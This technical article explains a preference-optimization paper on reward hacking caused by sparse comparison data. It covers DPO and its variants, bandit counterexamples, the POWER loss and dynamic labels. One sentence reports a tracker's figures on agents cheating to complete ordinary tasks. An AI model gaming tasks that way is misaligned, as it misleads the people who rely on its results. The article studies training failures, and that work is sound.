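# "Sail into the Headwind" and POWER-DL, a method against reward hacking in preference optimization

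## Why does preference training go wrong where data are sparse?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. Each record in the dataset holds a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person or an AI judge preferred. Training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Developers use the method late in building a chat model, when the model can already write fluently and follow simple instructions. In the offline version, the dataset stays fixed during training.

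In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), of Meta's FAIR laboratory, argue that chance harms preference training in two distinct ways when a fixed dataset rarely compares some responses. They propose a remedy for each: a training objective named POWER, and preference labels that change during training. They call the combined method POWER-DL. They base their case that existing methods need a remedy on two results about decision problems small enough to work through by hand.

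### From comparisons to a trained model

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that a model gives that response. The theory assumes a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number for how good the response is. A model's quality $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward of its responses. Nobody observes the true reward directly. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about preference labels, links it to what people do observe:

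$$P(y^1 \text{ beats } y^0) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y^1) - r^*(x,y^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two equally good responses each win half the time. If one is better by one unit of reward, it wins 73% of comparisons, so a single label has a 27% chance of favoring the worse response.

The classical recipe has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the labels by maximum likelihood. They then train the language model to maximize

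$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved away from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. In the exact solution to this problem, $\pi(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$.

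Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), due to Rafailov and colleagues, turns that solution around. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the extra term cancels whenever one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry likelihood leaves a single loss with no separate reward model. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, it is

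$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right].$$

The margin inside the sigmoid measures how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the initial model. The loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. If a pair is compared many times with mixed results, the opposing preferences balance at some finite margin. A pair compared only once has no opposing preference, so training can keep increasing its margin.

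Several methods modify this loss. IPO, from Azar and colleagues, replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that pulls the difference of log-ratios toward a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, leaves the initial model out of the loss, divides each log-probability by the response's length, and requires a margin $\gamma$. DPO+SFT adds a supervised fine-tuning term that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) derives Chi-PO, which replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This amounts to adding a chi-squared divergence penalty to the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty grows much faster than KL when the ratio is large.

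### Bad luck in two directions

Reward hacking occurs when training against an imperfect reward yields a model that does poorly by the true one. The reward may be misspecified, in which case even unlimited data would not correct it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a sense of that problem as of December 2026. Across 25 scenarios that measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Annotators may also be biased or disagree with each other. Rashidinejad and Tian set these causes aside by assuming that the labels follow the true reward exactly as the Bradley-Terry model prescribes. In their analysis, reward hacking comes only from sampling error where the dataset has few comparisons.

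Sampling error can make a rarely compared response look better or worse than it is. In Type I reward hacking, such a response is poor but looks good by chance, and training raises its probability. In Type II, it is good but looks bad by chance, and training lowers its probability below the initial model's.

Research on offline reinforcement learning, the older field that studies decisions from fixed data, has mostly focused on poor responses that look good because data on them are sparse. Its standard remedy is pessimism, which means treating options with little data as worse than they look. A learner in that field usually starts with only a dataset, so the only mismatch to worry about is between the data and the behavior it ends up with. Preference training also starts with a competent model, and the dataset may come from other models altogether, so there can be a second mismatch between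 the data and the initial model. Something the initial model already does well may hardly appear in the comparisons, and one label that happens to favor a worse response can train the model out of it. Pessimism doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, since it lowers the estimated value of whatever the data cover thinly.

### One unlucky comparison

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns a three-armed bandit, a problem with no prompts and only three possible responses, or arms. The model has one parameter $\theta$ per arm, between 0 and 1, and picks arm $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta(y)}$. Arm 1 has reward 1 and arm 3 has reward 0. The dataset has $N$ comparisons, each of which compares arm 1 to arm 2 with probability $1 - 1/N$ and to arm 3 with probability $1/N$. The good arm appears in every comparison, so the data cover it as well as possible.

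The chance that arm 3 turns up exactly once is

$$N \cdot \frac1N\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1} = \left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1} \ge \frac1e \approx 0.37.$$

In that single comparison, arm 3 beats arm 1 with probability $\sigma(-1) = 1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. So with probability at least 0.099, whatever the size of the dataset, arm 3 appears in exactly one comparison and wrongly wins it.

To simplify the algebra, Rashidinejad and Tian suppose that an oracle supplies the best values of $\theta(1)$ and $\theta(2)$, so training only has to find $\theta(3)$. This parameter appears in one term of the DPO loss, $\log\sigma\big(\beta(\theta(3)-\theta_0(3))\big)$, where $\theta_0$ is its initial value. The term increases with $\theta(3)$ for every positive $\beta$, so the optimum is the cap, $\theta(3)=1$. The term has a weight of only $1/N$, but this doesn't change the optimum because no other term depends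 on $\theta(3)$.

How much this costs depends on the second arm and the starting point, and the proof uses two versions.

In Instance 1, arm 2 is worthless and the initial model picks all three arms equally. The best policy within the parameter limits earns an expected reward of $e/(e+2) = 0.576$, while DPO's earns $e/(2e+1) = 0.422$. The instance is slightly weaker evidence against DPO than this gap suggests, because DPO still improves on the initial model, which earns only 0.333. Arm 3's parameter also starts at the cap, so if the dataset had contained no comparison of arm 3, gradient training would have left that parameter unchanged and ended at the same 0.422. DPO falls short because it fails to lower arm 3's parameter, and the data hold almost no evidence about that arm.

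Instance 2 shows the problem more clearly. Arm 2 is now as good as arm 1, and the initial model already gives both a higher probability than arm 3, for an expected reward of $2e/(2e+1) = 0.845$. No policy in the class does better. A single label causes DPO to move $\theta(3)$ from 0 to 1, which makes all three arms equally likely. Arm 3's probability rises from 16% to 33%, and the expected reward falls to 0.667.

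SimPO fails in both instances, for any $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The proof for IPO uses Instance 1 and holds for any positive $\tau$, and the proof for chi-PO uses Instance 2 and holds for $\beta$ up to 1/3. The IPO proof doesn't use Instance 2 because IPO's loss there is smallest at $\theta(3) = \min(1, 1/(2\tau))$, so the damage is complete only for $\tau \le 1/2$ and shrinks as $\tau$ grows beyond that.

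### Losing what the model already had

Proposition 2 reverses the rewards. Arms 1 and 2 have reward 0, and arm 3 has reward 1. The initial model is already the best in its class. It picks arm 3 with probability 0.576, so its expected reward is also 0.576. The comparison frequencies stay the same, so arm 3 appears about once in the dataset. With probability at least 0.099, it appears in exactly one comparison and loses it.

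DPO now has a term that decreases in $\theta(3)$, and the parameter drops from 1 to its floor of 0. The initial model needed no improvement, but the trained model chooses uniformly at random among the three arms, which lowers the expected reward from 0.576 to 0.333.

Adding an SFT term does not help. The term raises the likelihood of chosen responses, and arm 3 is never chosen in this event, so the term pushes the policy in the same direction as the unlucky label. (The printed proof mistakenly counts one chosen sample for arm 3. Correcting this strengthens the conclusion.) POWER, which includes an SFT term, finds the best policy in the bandits of Proposition 1 but also fails in this one, which is why POWER-DL adds changing labels.

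The table gives the expected reward after training in the unlucky event, with the settings for which Rashidinejad and Tian prove the failure.

| Method | Prop. 1, Instance 1 (best: 0.576) | Prop. 1, Instance 2 (best: 0.845) | Prop. 2 (best: 0.576) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.422, any β | 0.667, any β | 0.333, any β |
| SimPO | 0.422, any β, γ | 0.667, any β, γ | 0.333, any β, γ |
| IPO | 0.422, any τ | not in the proof | 0.333 for τ ≤ 1/2, rising to 0.452 at τ = 1 |
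| Chi-PO | not in the proof | 0.667, β ≤ 1/3 | 0.333, β ≤ 1 |
| DPO+SFT | not in the proof | not in the proof | 0.333, any β and SFT weight |

### Why a KL penalty does not help

The usual defense against reward hacking is to keep the trained model close to the initial one, and DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty for this purpose. In these bandits, the penalty fails for two reasons.

KL divergence measures how far the trained model is from the initial model, but it doesn't account for how many comparisons include each response. In Instance 1, the best policy is 0.123 nats from the initial model (a nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms), while the policy DPO finds is only 0.081 nats away, so a penalty on KL divergence favors the worse policy.

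The penalty also cannot contain a reward estimate that can grow without limit. When one response beats another in their only comparison, no finite reward gap maximizes the likelihood. Since the solution multiplies the initial probabilities by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, a large enough $\hat r$ overwhelms any $\beta$. This is why the DPO results do not depend on $\beta$. In Proposition 2, the initial model was already optimal and had zero divergence, yet the loss still improves as training moves the model away from that starting point.

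IPO is a partial exception, because its squared error has a finite target. In the bandit of Proposition 2, its solution is $\theta(3) = \max(0,\, 1 - 1/(2\tau))$, which approaches the correct value of 1 as $\tau$ grows, so the proposition only covers $\tau$ up to 1. But a large $\tau$ protects the model by shrinking what it learns from every pair in the dataset to almost nothing. At $\tau = 10$, the good arm keeps a parameter of 0.95, but a pair with thousands of comparisons and a true reward gap of 1 ends up with a learned gap of about 0.02.

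### How much the bandits prove

Both propositions hold for every dataset size $N$, but the worst case they describe changes with $N$. The rare comparison has frequency $1/N$, so the dataset always contains about one comparison of arm 3. If the data distribution is fixed instead, the error becomes less likely as the dataset grows. Suppose 1% of comparisons involve arm 3. A dataset of 100 then contains about one of them, and the bad event has a probability near 10%. With 1,000 comparisons there are about ten, and the chance that arm 3 wins more than half of ten is roughly 3%. With a hundred comparisons of arm 3, that chance is below 1 in 100,000.

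That is only partly reassuring for language models. There are so many possible responses that almost any particular pair occurs once or never, however big the dataset. The result therefore depends on how far a network generalizes from one response to similar ones. The bandit examples don't capture this, because each arm has its own parameter.

The limits on the parameters reduce the damage. Without them, $\theta(3)$ would grow indefinitely in both instances of Proposition 1 and the expected reward would fall toward zero. The limits also keep all policies in the class close to each other, which partly explains why reward hacking can occur at a small divergence. Both propositions describe the exact optimum of each loss, which training may not reach if it stops after one or two passes over the data. A term with weight $1/N$ produces a gradient of that size, so the number of steps gradient descent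 needs to bring $\theta(3)$ to its limit grows with $N$.

Proposition 1 does not depend on the oracle for DPO, SimPO and IPO, although the oracle seems its most artificial assumption. Without it, DPO and SimPO would still send $\theta(3)$ to the cap, and IPO would still rank arm 3 at least level with arm 1. In Instance 1, no choice of the other two parameters could then give a reward above 0.422, so the oracle can only improve these methods' results. The proof for chi-PO does depend on the oracle. Chi-PO's loss contains the probabilities themselves, so $\theta(3)$ also affects the terms for arms 1 and 2. Those terms cancel in the proof only because the oracle has set the two arms exactly equal. They would not cancel with parameters fitted to real, slightly uneven win counts, and they have nearly all the weight in the loss.

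In the conference version of *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) compare Proposition 1 with earlier arguments that DPO over-optimizes. One of those arguments needed unbounded rewards, another needed parameters to change without any data, and a third relied on events whose probability tends to zero. Proposition 1 needs none of these, which makes it the firmer result within its own assumptions. The conference version also draws a narrower conclusion than the 2024 text, which said that a small divergence from the initial model does not provide enough pessimism and named chi-PO among the methods concerned. The later text limits this conclusion to KL divergence and gives DPO and IPO as examples, although the proposition still covers chi-PO.

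That caution is apt, because chi-PO comes with a guarantee of its own. Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ by $C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, which equals 1 for the initial model itself and grows as $\pi$ favors responses that the initial model rarely gives. They prove that, with $\beta$ tuned to the policy in question, chi-PO falls short of any policy $\pi^*$ by at most an amount of order

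$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The bound leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For DPO the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The difference comes from how far each penalty lets a probability grow. Under KL alone, the optimal policy can multiply an initial probability by up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the largest reward. With the chi-squared term the factor is about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is roughly 22,000 against 11.

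This does not contradict either proposition, because Huang and colleagues assume that both responses in every pair are sampled from the initial model. In that case, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ describes both the data and the starting point, so distance from it tracks coverage. The bandits are designed to violate this assumption. If pairs were sampled from the initial model of Instance 2, about 13% would compare arm 1 with arm 3. That is 130 comparisons in a dataset of 1,000, where the construction allows only one. The figure would be 24% in the bandit of Proposition 2. Chi-PO's guarantee therefore applies when developers generate fresh pairs from the model they are about to train, but not when they reuse comparisons collected from other models, as many do.

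## How does POWER guard against poor responses that look good?

Rashidinejad and Tian train the model against the least favorable reward function that still fits the comparison labels. POWER's pessimism therefore comes from the comparisons, and its objective, unlike chi-PO's, leaves out the initial model.

### From weighted entropy to a loss

The derivation starts from a generalization of Shannon entropy that Silviu Guiaşu defined in 1971. For a distribution $p$ with a non-negative weight $w(y)$ on each outcome,

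$$H_w(p) = -\sum_y w(y)\,p(y)\log p(y).$$

When all weights equal 1, this is Shannon entropy. POWER replaces the KL penalty of the classical method with a weighted-entropy bonus, so for a given reward $r$ the model maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \beta H_w(\pi)$. The bonus favors spreading probability over many responses, and $\beta$ sets how much reward the model may give up for that spread.

Maximizing a single fitted reward would repeat the failure in the bandits, so POWER lets an imaginary adversary choose the reward:

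$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\; L_{\mathrm{BT}}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] + \beta H_w(\pi)\Big).$$

$L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. The adversary tries to lower the policy's reward, but any reward that contradicts the labels raises $L_{\mathrm{BT}}$. Even a small distortion raises it a lot when the data contain thousands of comparisons for a response, but hardly at all when they contain only one. The adversary can therefore sharply lower the reward of rarely compared responses, and a policy that relies on them scores badly. A larger $\eta$ gives $L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ less relative weight, which makes the method more pessimistic.

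POWER measures the policy's reward relative to that of a baseline policy $\pi'$. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences, so without a baseline the adversary could lower the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount and still fit the labels equally well. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels such shifts. Rashidinejad and Tian use the distribution of chosen responses as the baseline because the data cover it.

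Solving this directly would mean searching for the worst reward after every update to the model. Swapping the maximum and the minimum avoids the search, because the best policy for a fixed reward has a known form. Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem permits the swap if the candidate rewards form a compact set and the objective is "convex-like" in the reward, meaning that for any weighted average of two candidates' objective values, some single candidate gives a value at least as low under every policy. Linear reward models can meet these conditions. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent need not form a convex set, so for language models the swap is an assumption. With positive $\beta$ and positive weights, the entropy bonus makes the objective strictly concave in the policy, so each reward has exactly one best policy, and the policy found after the swap also solves the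 original problem.

For a fixed reward, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y|x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_x + \beta w(y)\big[1+\log \pi_r(y|x)\big],$$

where the multiplier $\lambda_x$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y') = \beta\left(w(y)\big[1+\log\pi_r(y|x)\big] - w(y')\big[1+\log\pi_r(y'|x)\big]\right).$$

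DPO makes the same move with log-ratios to the initial model. Putting the gap into $L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ yields a loss on preference pairs. In the rest of the objective, the entropy bonus cancels the policy's own log-probabilities and leaves a weighted SFT term on the baseline's responses. With weights of one over response length in tokens, the loss to minimize is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\bigg[\log\sigma\bigg(\beta\bigg[\frac{1+\log\pi(y^+|x)}{|y^+|}-\frac{1+\log\pi(y^-|x)}{|y^-|}\bigg]\bigg)+\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y^+|x)}{|y^+|}\bigg].$$

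The preference term raises the chosen response's average log-probability per token relative to the rejected one's, and the 1 in each numerator adds a small margin that depends on the lengths of the two responses. The SFT term, which is the only part left from the adversary, raises the chosen response's log-probability in absolute terms.

The printed loss only approximates the max-min problem, because one step in this derivation is not exact. The substitution also leaves a term equal to $\eta\beta$ times the average weight $w(y)$ of the policy's own responses. The 2024 proof drops this term as independent of the reward, which is true when all weights are equal. With weights of $1/|y|$, however, the average depends on the length of the policy's responses. For 200-token responses it is only 0.005 before scaling by $\eta\beta$, so dropping the term should hardly affect the training of chat models.

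### The guarantee and its constants

Theorem 1 concerns the policy $\hat\pi$ that solves the max-min problem exactly. Take any other policy $\pi$ as a yardstick. With probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a numerical constant in front of the error,

$$J(\hat\pi) \gtrsim J(\pi) - \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big(\big(C^2+1\big)\big(1+e^{R}\big)^2\,\iota + H_w(\pi)\Big), \qquad \iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}.$$

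$N$ is the number of comparisons, and $\mathcal N$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole candidate class closely. $C$, the concentrability coefficient, measures how well the data cover $\pi$. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of the error in the estimated advantage of $\pi$ over the baseline to the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. If $\pi$ favors responses that never appear in the comparisons, a candidate can have no error on the compared pairs and still have a large error in the advantage of $\pi$. $C$ is then infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing.

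So POWER does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover, and four times as many comparisons halve the error. Poorly covered responses elsewhere do not enter the bound, which is what protection against Type I reward hacking requires. The theorem assumes that

- the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward is among the candidates;
- all candidate rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\mathcal N$ is finite;
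- $C$ is finite for the yardstick;
- $\beta = 1/\sqrt N$, and $\eta$ is proportional to $\iota/\big((1+e^R)^2\sqrt N\big)$.

In the proof, a reward that misjudges the compared pairs by $\Delta$ can undervalue the yardstick by at most $C\Delta$, while its loss of fit, in the same units, is of order $\Delta^2/\big(\eta(1+e^R)^4\big)$. (The printed proof omits a square at this step, but the final bound accounts for it.) For large $\Delta$ the loss of fit exceeds the undervaluation, which limits the harm the adversary can do to order $C^2\eta(1+e^R)^4$. Sampling noise adds a term of order $\iota^2/(\eta N)$. With the prescribed $\eta$, both terms shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.

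The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is large because the size of a big reward gap is hard to infer from labels. The better response wins almost every time, whether the gap is 5 or 6. The factor is about 14 for $R=1$ and about 22,000 for $R=5$. The largest preference dataset in Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments has about 61,000 comparisons, and $22{,}000/\sqrt{61{,}000}$ is about 90, while the reward only ranges from 0 to 5. The theorem shows how the error scales, but it doesn't give a useful numerical bound for a real training run.

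The length weights tighten the entropy part of the bound. Without them, a response of up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 can have a Shannon entropy of about $2048 \times \log 128{,}000 \approx 24{,}000$ nats. For a response of known length $|y|$, the entropy is at most $|y|\log|\mathcal V|$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size, and a weight of $1/|y|$ reduces this to $\log|\mathcal V|$. Uncertainty about the length adds at most $\log 2048$, so the total is at most $\log 128{,}000 + \log 2048 \approx 11.8 + 7.6$, or about 19. With 61,000 comparisons, the entropy part's contribution to the error falls from roughly 97 to 0.08.

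The gain over a KL penalty is harder to state in general. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) solve the same max-min problem with a KL penalty and get DPO with an added SFT term. Their bound has the same coverage term and exponential constant, but the yardstick's KL divergence from the initial model replaces $H_w(\pi)$. For a yardstick close to the initial model, their bound can be better. But KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a difference of 0.1 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 200 tokens, which is more than the weighted entropy can reach. Rashidinejad and Tian argue that a KL penalty therefore makes a model learn too little from responses that the data cover well but the initial model rarely gives.

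Rashidinejad and Tian don't set $\beta$ as the theorem prescribes when they train their models. With 61,000 comparisons, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.004, but they select values between 1 and 20. At $\beta = 10$, the entropy step of the proof alone would allow a loss of up to 190 units of reward.

### What the SFT term does in the bandits

Proposition 4 returns to the bandit in which the poor arm 3 appears in one comparison and wins it. All responses there have length one, so the length weights play no part. In Instance 1 the oracle supplies $\theta(1)=1$ and $\theta(2)=0$, and POWER maximizes over $\theta(3)$

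$$\frac1N\log\sigma\big(\beta(\theta(3)-1)\big)+\eta\beta\left[\frac{\theta(3)}{N}-\log\big(e^{\theta(3)}+e+1\big)\right].$$

The preference term pushes $\theta(3)$ up with a slope of at most $\beta/N$. In the SFT term, the slope is $\eta\beta$ times $1/N$ minus arm 3's probability. That probability is never below $p = 1/(2+e) = 0.21$, its value at $\theta(3)=0$. The total slope is therefore negative everywhere if $(1+\eta)/N < \eta p$, which means

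$$\eta > \frac{1}{Np-1} = \frac{2+e}{N-(2+e)}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons, any $\eta$ above 0.0047 is enough. POWER then sets $\theta(3)$ to 0 and achieves the best possible 0.576, compared with 0.422 for DPO. The printed proof covers only this instance. The same calculation applies to Instance 2, where arms 1 and 2 are equally good, with $p = 1/(1+2e)$. The threshold becomes $(1+2e)/(N-(1+2e))$, or 0.0065 for 1,000 comparisons.

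Without the SFT term, POWER would fail as SimPO does, because only the upward push would remain. The SFT term also prevents this failure without the rest of POWER. DPO+SFT has the same SFT term, and its preference term also has a slope of at most $\beta/N$, so it avoids the failure at the same thresholds. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which does not list DPO+SFT among the methods that fail. The bandit is therefore evidence for the SFT term, but not for preferring weighted entropy to KL.

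The result holds "for any $\beta$" only because of the oracle. If POWER had to learn the gap between arms 1 and 2 from a 73% win rate, the gap would settle near $1/\beta$ for $\beta$ above 1 and a small $\eta$. At $\beta=10$, arm 3 would still end up at the bottom, but arm 2 would stay close to arm 1, and the expected reward would be about 0.44.

Language models pose a more serious difficulty. Maximum likelihood pulls each response's probability toward its share of the chosen responses. Arm 3 has a share of $1/N$ and a probability of at least 0.15 in either instance, so the SFT term lowers its probability. A particular 200-token response has a probability far below $1/N$, even if it appears in the data, so the SFT term raises the probability of a chosen response whether it won by luck or deserved to win. The protection carries over only if the network generalizes across similar responses,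 so that many well-supported winners of one kind draw probability away from a kind that rarely wins.

The same pull explains why POWER fails in the Type II bandit for any $\eta$, as DPO+SFT does. Maximum likelihood on chosen responses cannot distinguish a rare good response from a rare bad one.

### How far POWER differs from SimPO

Let $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$ be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, $n^{\pm}$ their lengths, and $\rho^{\pm}$ their log-ratios to the initial model.

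| Method | Inside the sigmoid | SFT term (to maximize) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO+SFT | $\beta(\rho^+-\rho^-)$ | $\eta\beta\,\log\pi(y^+)$ |
| SimPO | $\beta(a^+-a^-)-\gamma$ | none |
| POWER | $\beta(a^+-a^-+1/n^+-1/n^-)$ | $\eta\beta\,a^+$ |

POWER's margin follows from its derivation, while SimPO's is a hyperparameter to tune. The derived margin is tiny, at 0.0025 nats per token for a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 400. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, recommend setting $\gamma$ to 0.5–1.5 and $\beta$ to 2.0–2.5, which requires the chosen response to lead by 0.2 to 0.75 nats per token. POWER is effectively SimPO with $\gamma=0$ plus a length-normalized SFT term.

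When Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's margin by setting $\gamma$ to zero, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% for a lightly fine-tuned Mistral-7B and from 32.1% to 30.9% for Mistral's chat model. But a larger margin lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses, and beyond some point output quality declined. They acknowledge that because SimPO has no term tying the trained model to the initial one, it could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates. They saw no such collapse with careful tuning, which they attribute partly to small learning rates and varied data.

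Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, later derived SimPO in much the same way as POWER. They start with an objective of reward plus $\alpha$ times Shannon entropy, solve for the reward, and then set $\alpha = \beta/|y|$. The normalizing term cancels between two responses only if $\alpha$ is the same for both, so this last step is not exact when the responses differ in length. POWER's weighted entropy includes the lengths in the objective from the start, which adds the small margin $1/n^+-1/n^-$ as a correction.

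Çağatan and Akgün also tested whether an entropy bonus prevents reward hacking when a model trains on its own fresh samples, scored by a fixed reward model. They trained Pythia models, which are open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized at every entropy setting. At $10^{-7}$, it beat reference summaries about half the time, up from 30–35% before training, but it did equally well without an entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point, even at $5\times10^{-8}$, while training with a KL penalty worked at $10^{-6}$. Entropy rose in the runs that failed.

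These runs had neither POWER's adversarial reward nor an SFT term, and they were not confined to a fixed dataset, so they don't refute Theorem 1. They are consistent with the bandit calculation, in which entropy alone offers little protection. In POWER, weighted entropy makes the problem solvable in one step and normalizes for length, while the SFT term protects against labels that favor poor responses by chance.

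### Other routes to the same protection

Pessimism can also come from an explicit reward model. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the language model to reproduce the reward gaps that a separate reward model assigns, and use a family of reward models to guard against errors in any one of them. Because the target gaps are finite, a single comparison cannot push the margin up without limit. This method requires extra models, which POWER avoids by solving for the adversary in closed form.

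An SFT term could also help for a reason that doesn't involve unlucky labels. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) starts from the common observation that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same amount, and the lost probability can go to responses that nobody has labeled. Liu and colleagues give a small example. Responses a, b and c have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0; a is correctly labeled as better than b, and no other pair is labeled. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, even if the policy gives half its probability to c. Adding an SFT term puts all the probability on a.

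Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a regularizer implicit in DPO's loss. They split the loss into a part that rewards responses for winning and a part that does not depend on the labels and keeps the model near its starting point. DPO computes the second part only on labeled pairs, where it cannot determine absolute probabilities. If it were computed over all possible responses, the ratio of final to initial probability would be the same for every unlabeled response, higher for net winners and lower for net losers. Their method approximates this by treating all unlabeled responses as one. They consider adding supervised terms a cruder fix that may work against the preferences the model is supposed to learn.

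POWER's preference term has the same weakness, since lowering $a^+$ and $a^-$ by equal amounts leaves it unchanged. The values of $\eta$ that Rashidinejad and Tian use, 0.0005 and 0.001, are also consistent with this explanation. For a single pair, the preference term's pull on the chosen response is proportional to one minus the predicted probability that it wins, and the SFT term's pull is proportional to $\eta$. At $\eta=0.001$, the SFT term becomes stronger only once the model predicts the label with 99.9% confidence. By then the preference term has almost no effect, and only the SFT term in the loss would keep the chosen response from becoming less likely.

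The two explanations lead to different predictions. If lucky labels are the main problem, the benefit of the SFT term should fade as the number of labels per pair grows. If drifting probabilities are the cause, the benefit should persist even when every pair has many accurate labels.

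## How do dynamic labels protect what the initial model does well?

POWER fails in the Type II bandit because one unlucky comparison counts in full, however rare it is. To address this, Rashidinejad and Tian change the preference labels during training. They want the model to adopt the preferences in the data where comparisons are plentiful and keep its initial preferences where comparisons are sparse.

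### From a gradient to a label

Let $y^1$ and $y^0$ be two arms of a softmax bandit, and let $d = \theta(y^1)-\theta(y^0)$ be the gap between their parameters. The model's preference for $y^1$ over $y^0$ is $\sigma(d)$. Let $\mu$ be the share of the dataset that compares these two arms, $p$ the share of those comparisons that $y^1$ wins, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. To keep the algebra short, Rashidinejad and Tian set $\beta$ and the entropy weights to 1 and leave out the SFT term.

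A label $l$ now controls how training uses the recorded results. At $l=1$ training follows them, at $l=0$ it reverses them, and at $l=1/2$ it favors neither response. One gradient step changes the gap to

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \alpha\mu\big[A_t - \sigma(d_t)\big], \qquad A_t = l_t\,p + (1-l_t)(1-p).$$

$A_t$ is the win rate that the model trains toward. With the label fixed at 1, $A_t$ equals $p$, so training stops when the model's preference matches the data.

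Setting the bracket to zero and solving for the label gives the stationary label, the value at which the pair has no gradient:

$$\bar l_t = \frac{\sigma(d_t)-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

It equals 1 when the model already agrees with the data and 1/2 when the model is indifferent. The actual label starts at 1, and after each step it closes a fraction $\gamma$ of its distance to the stationary label:

$$l_{t+1} = l_t + \gamma\,\big(\bar l_t - l_t\big).$$

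### Two speeds

Theorem 2 treats both updates as continuous in time. They are easiest to read in terms of the target $A$:

$$\dot d = \alpha\mu\,\big(A-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \dot A = \gamma\,\big(\sigma(d)-A\big), \qquad A_0 = p.$$

The gap changes at a rate set by $\alpha\mu$ to bring the model's preference closer to the target, while the target moves toward the model's preference at rate $\gamma$. Both stop changing once the preference equals the target, whatever the value, so the possible rest points form a line. Their relative speeds determine where on that line training ends.

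The sum $\gamma d + \alpha\mu A$ stays constant, because the two changes cancel in it. Comparing its value at the start and at rest gives

$$d_\infty - d_0 = \frac{\alpha\mu}{\gamma}\,\big(p-\sigma(d_\infty)\big).$$

The last factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot shift by more than $\alpha\mu/\gamma$. Suppose the learning rate is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and a pair makes up a thousandth of the data. Its gap moves by at most $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$, because the label adjusts long before the model does.

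For a pair that makes up nearly all the data, $\alpha\mu/\gamma$ is about 10. If the better response wins 73% of comparisons and the model starts with no preference, it ends up with a 66% preference for that response. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.01 raises this to 72%, but also lets the rare pair's gap move by up to 0.1. The rate $\gamma$ therefore sets how much data a pair needs before the model learns from it.

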